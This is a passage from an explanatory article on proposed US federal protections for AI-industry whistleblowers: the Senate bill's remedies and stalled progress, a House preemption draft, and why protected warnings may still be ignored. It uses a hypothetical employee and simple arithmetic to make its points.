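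According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill covers reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. She would have six years to bring a claim but would receive no reward for reporting, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Twice her lost pay may still be too little compensation in this industry. If Hanna earned a $300,000 salary and was out of work for a year, she would receive $600,000, and a court might have to decide whether her lost shares also counted as pay.

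Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-November that bill faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future", according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

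Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal law. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but whether employees in California would gain or lose protection would depend on the final wording.

### Protected but still ignored

Even a perfect whistleblower law could only stop Hanna's chief executive from punishing her. He could still release the model if he didn't believe her estimate of 2 per cent, or didn't care enough about it to miss the launch date. Nobody has publicly reported that the two OpenAI employees who warned top executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack suffered for it, but the executives still put speed first. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier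 letter from Congress.

Protection mainly removes fear, but many employees stay silent because they think speaking up is useless. Suppose 100 employees have well-founded concerns, 40 of them speak up, and their company acts on one warning in ten. The company then acts on four concerns. If a new law doubles the number who speak up, it acts on eight. If the law has no effect on how many speak up, but a new chief executive acts on half of all warnings, the company acts on 20, and more employees may then think it worth speaking up.

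Some protections, such as anonymity, may make a warning less persuasive. A chief executive can't ask the author of an anonymous note how she ran her tests, and may suspect that the note came from a colleague with a grudge. By contrast, when Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, his sincerity was hard to doubt. But the risk didn't prove that he was right, and a company that waits for such proof of sincerity will hear only from people who can afford to lose that much money.

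A rule can at least make a warning harder to dismiss. SB 53 requires quarterly reports that bring concerns to directors who might ask about them. Under the Senate bill, failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger would itself be a violation that employees could report. Hanna's chief executive could still launch the model, but he would have good reason to write down why he thought she was wrong.
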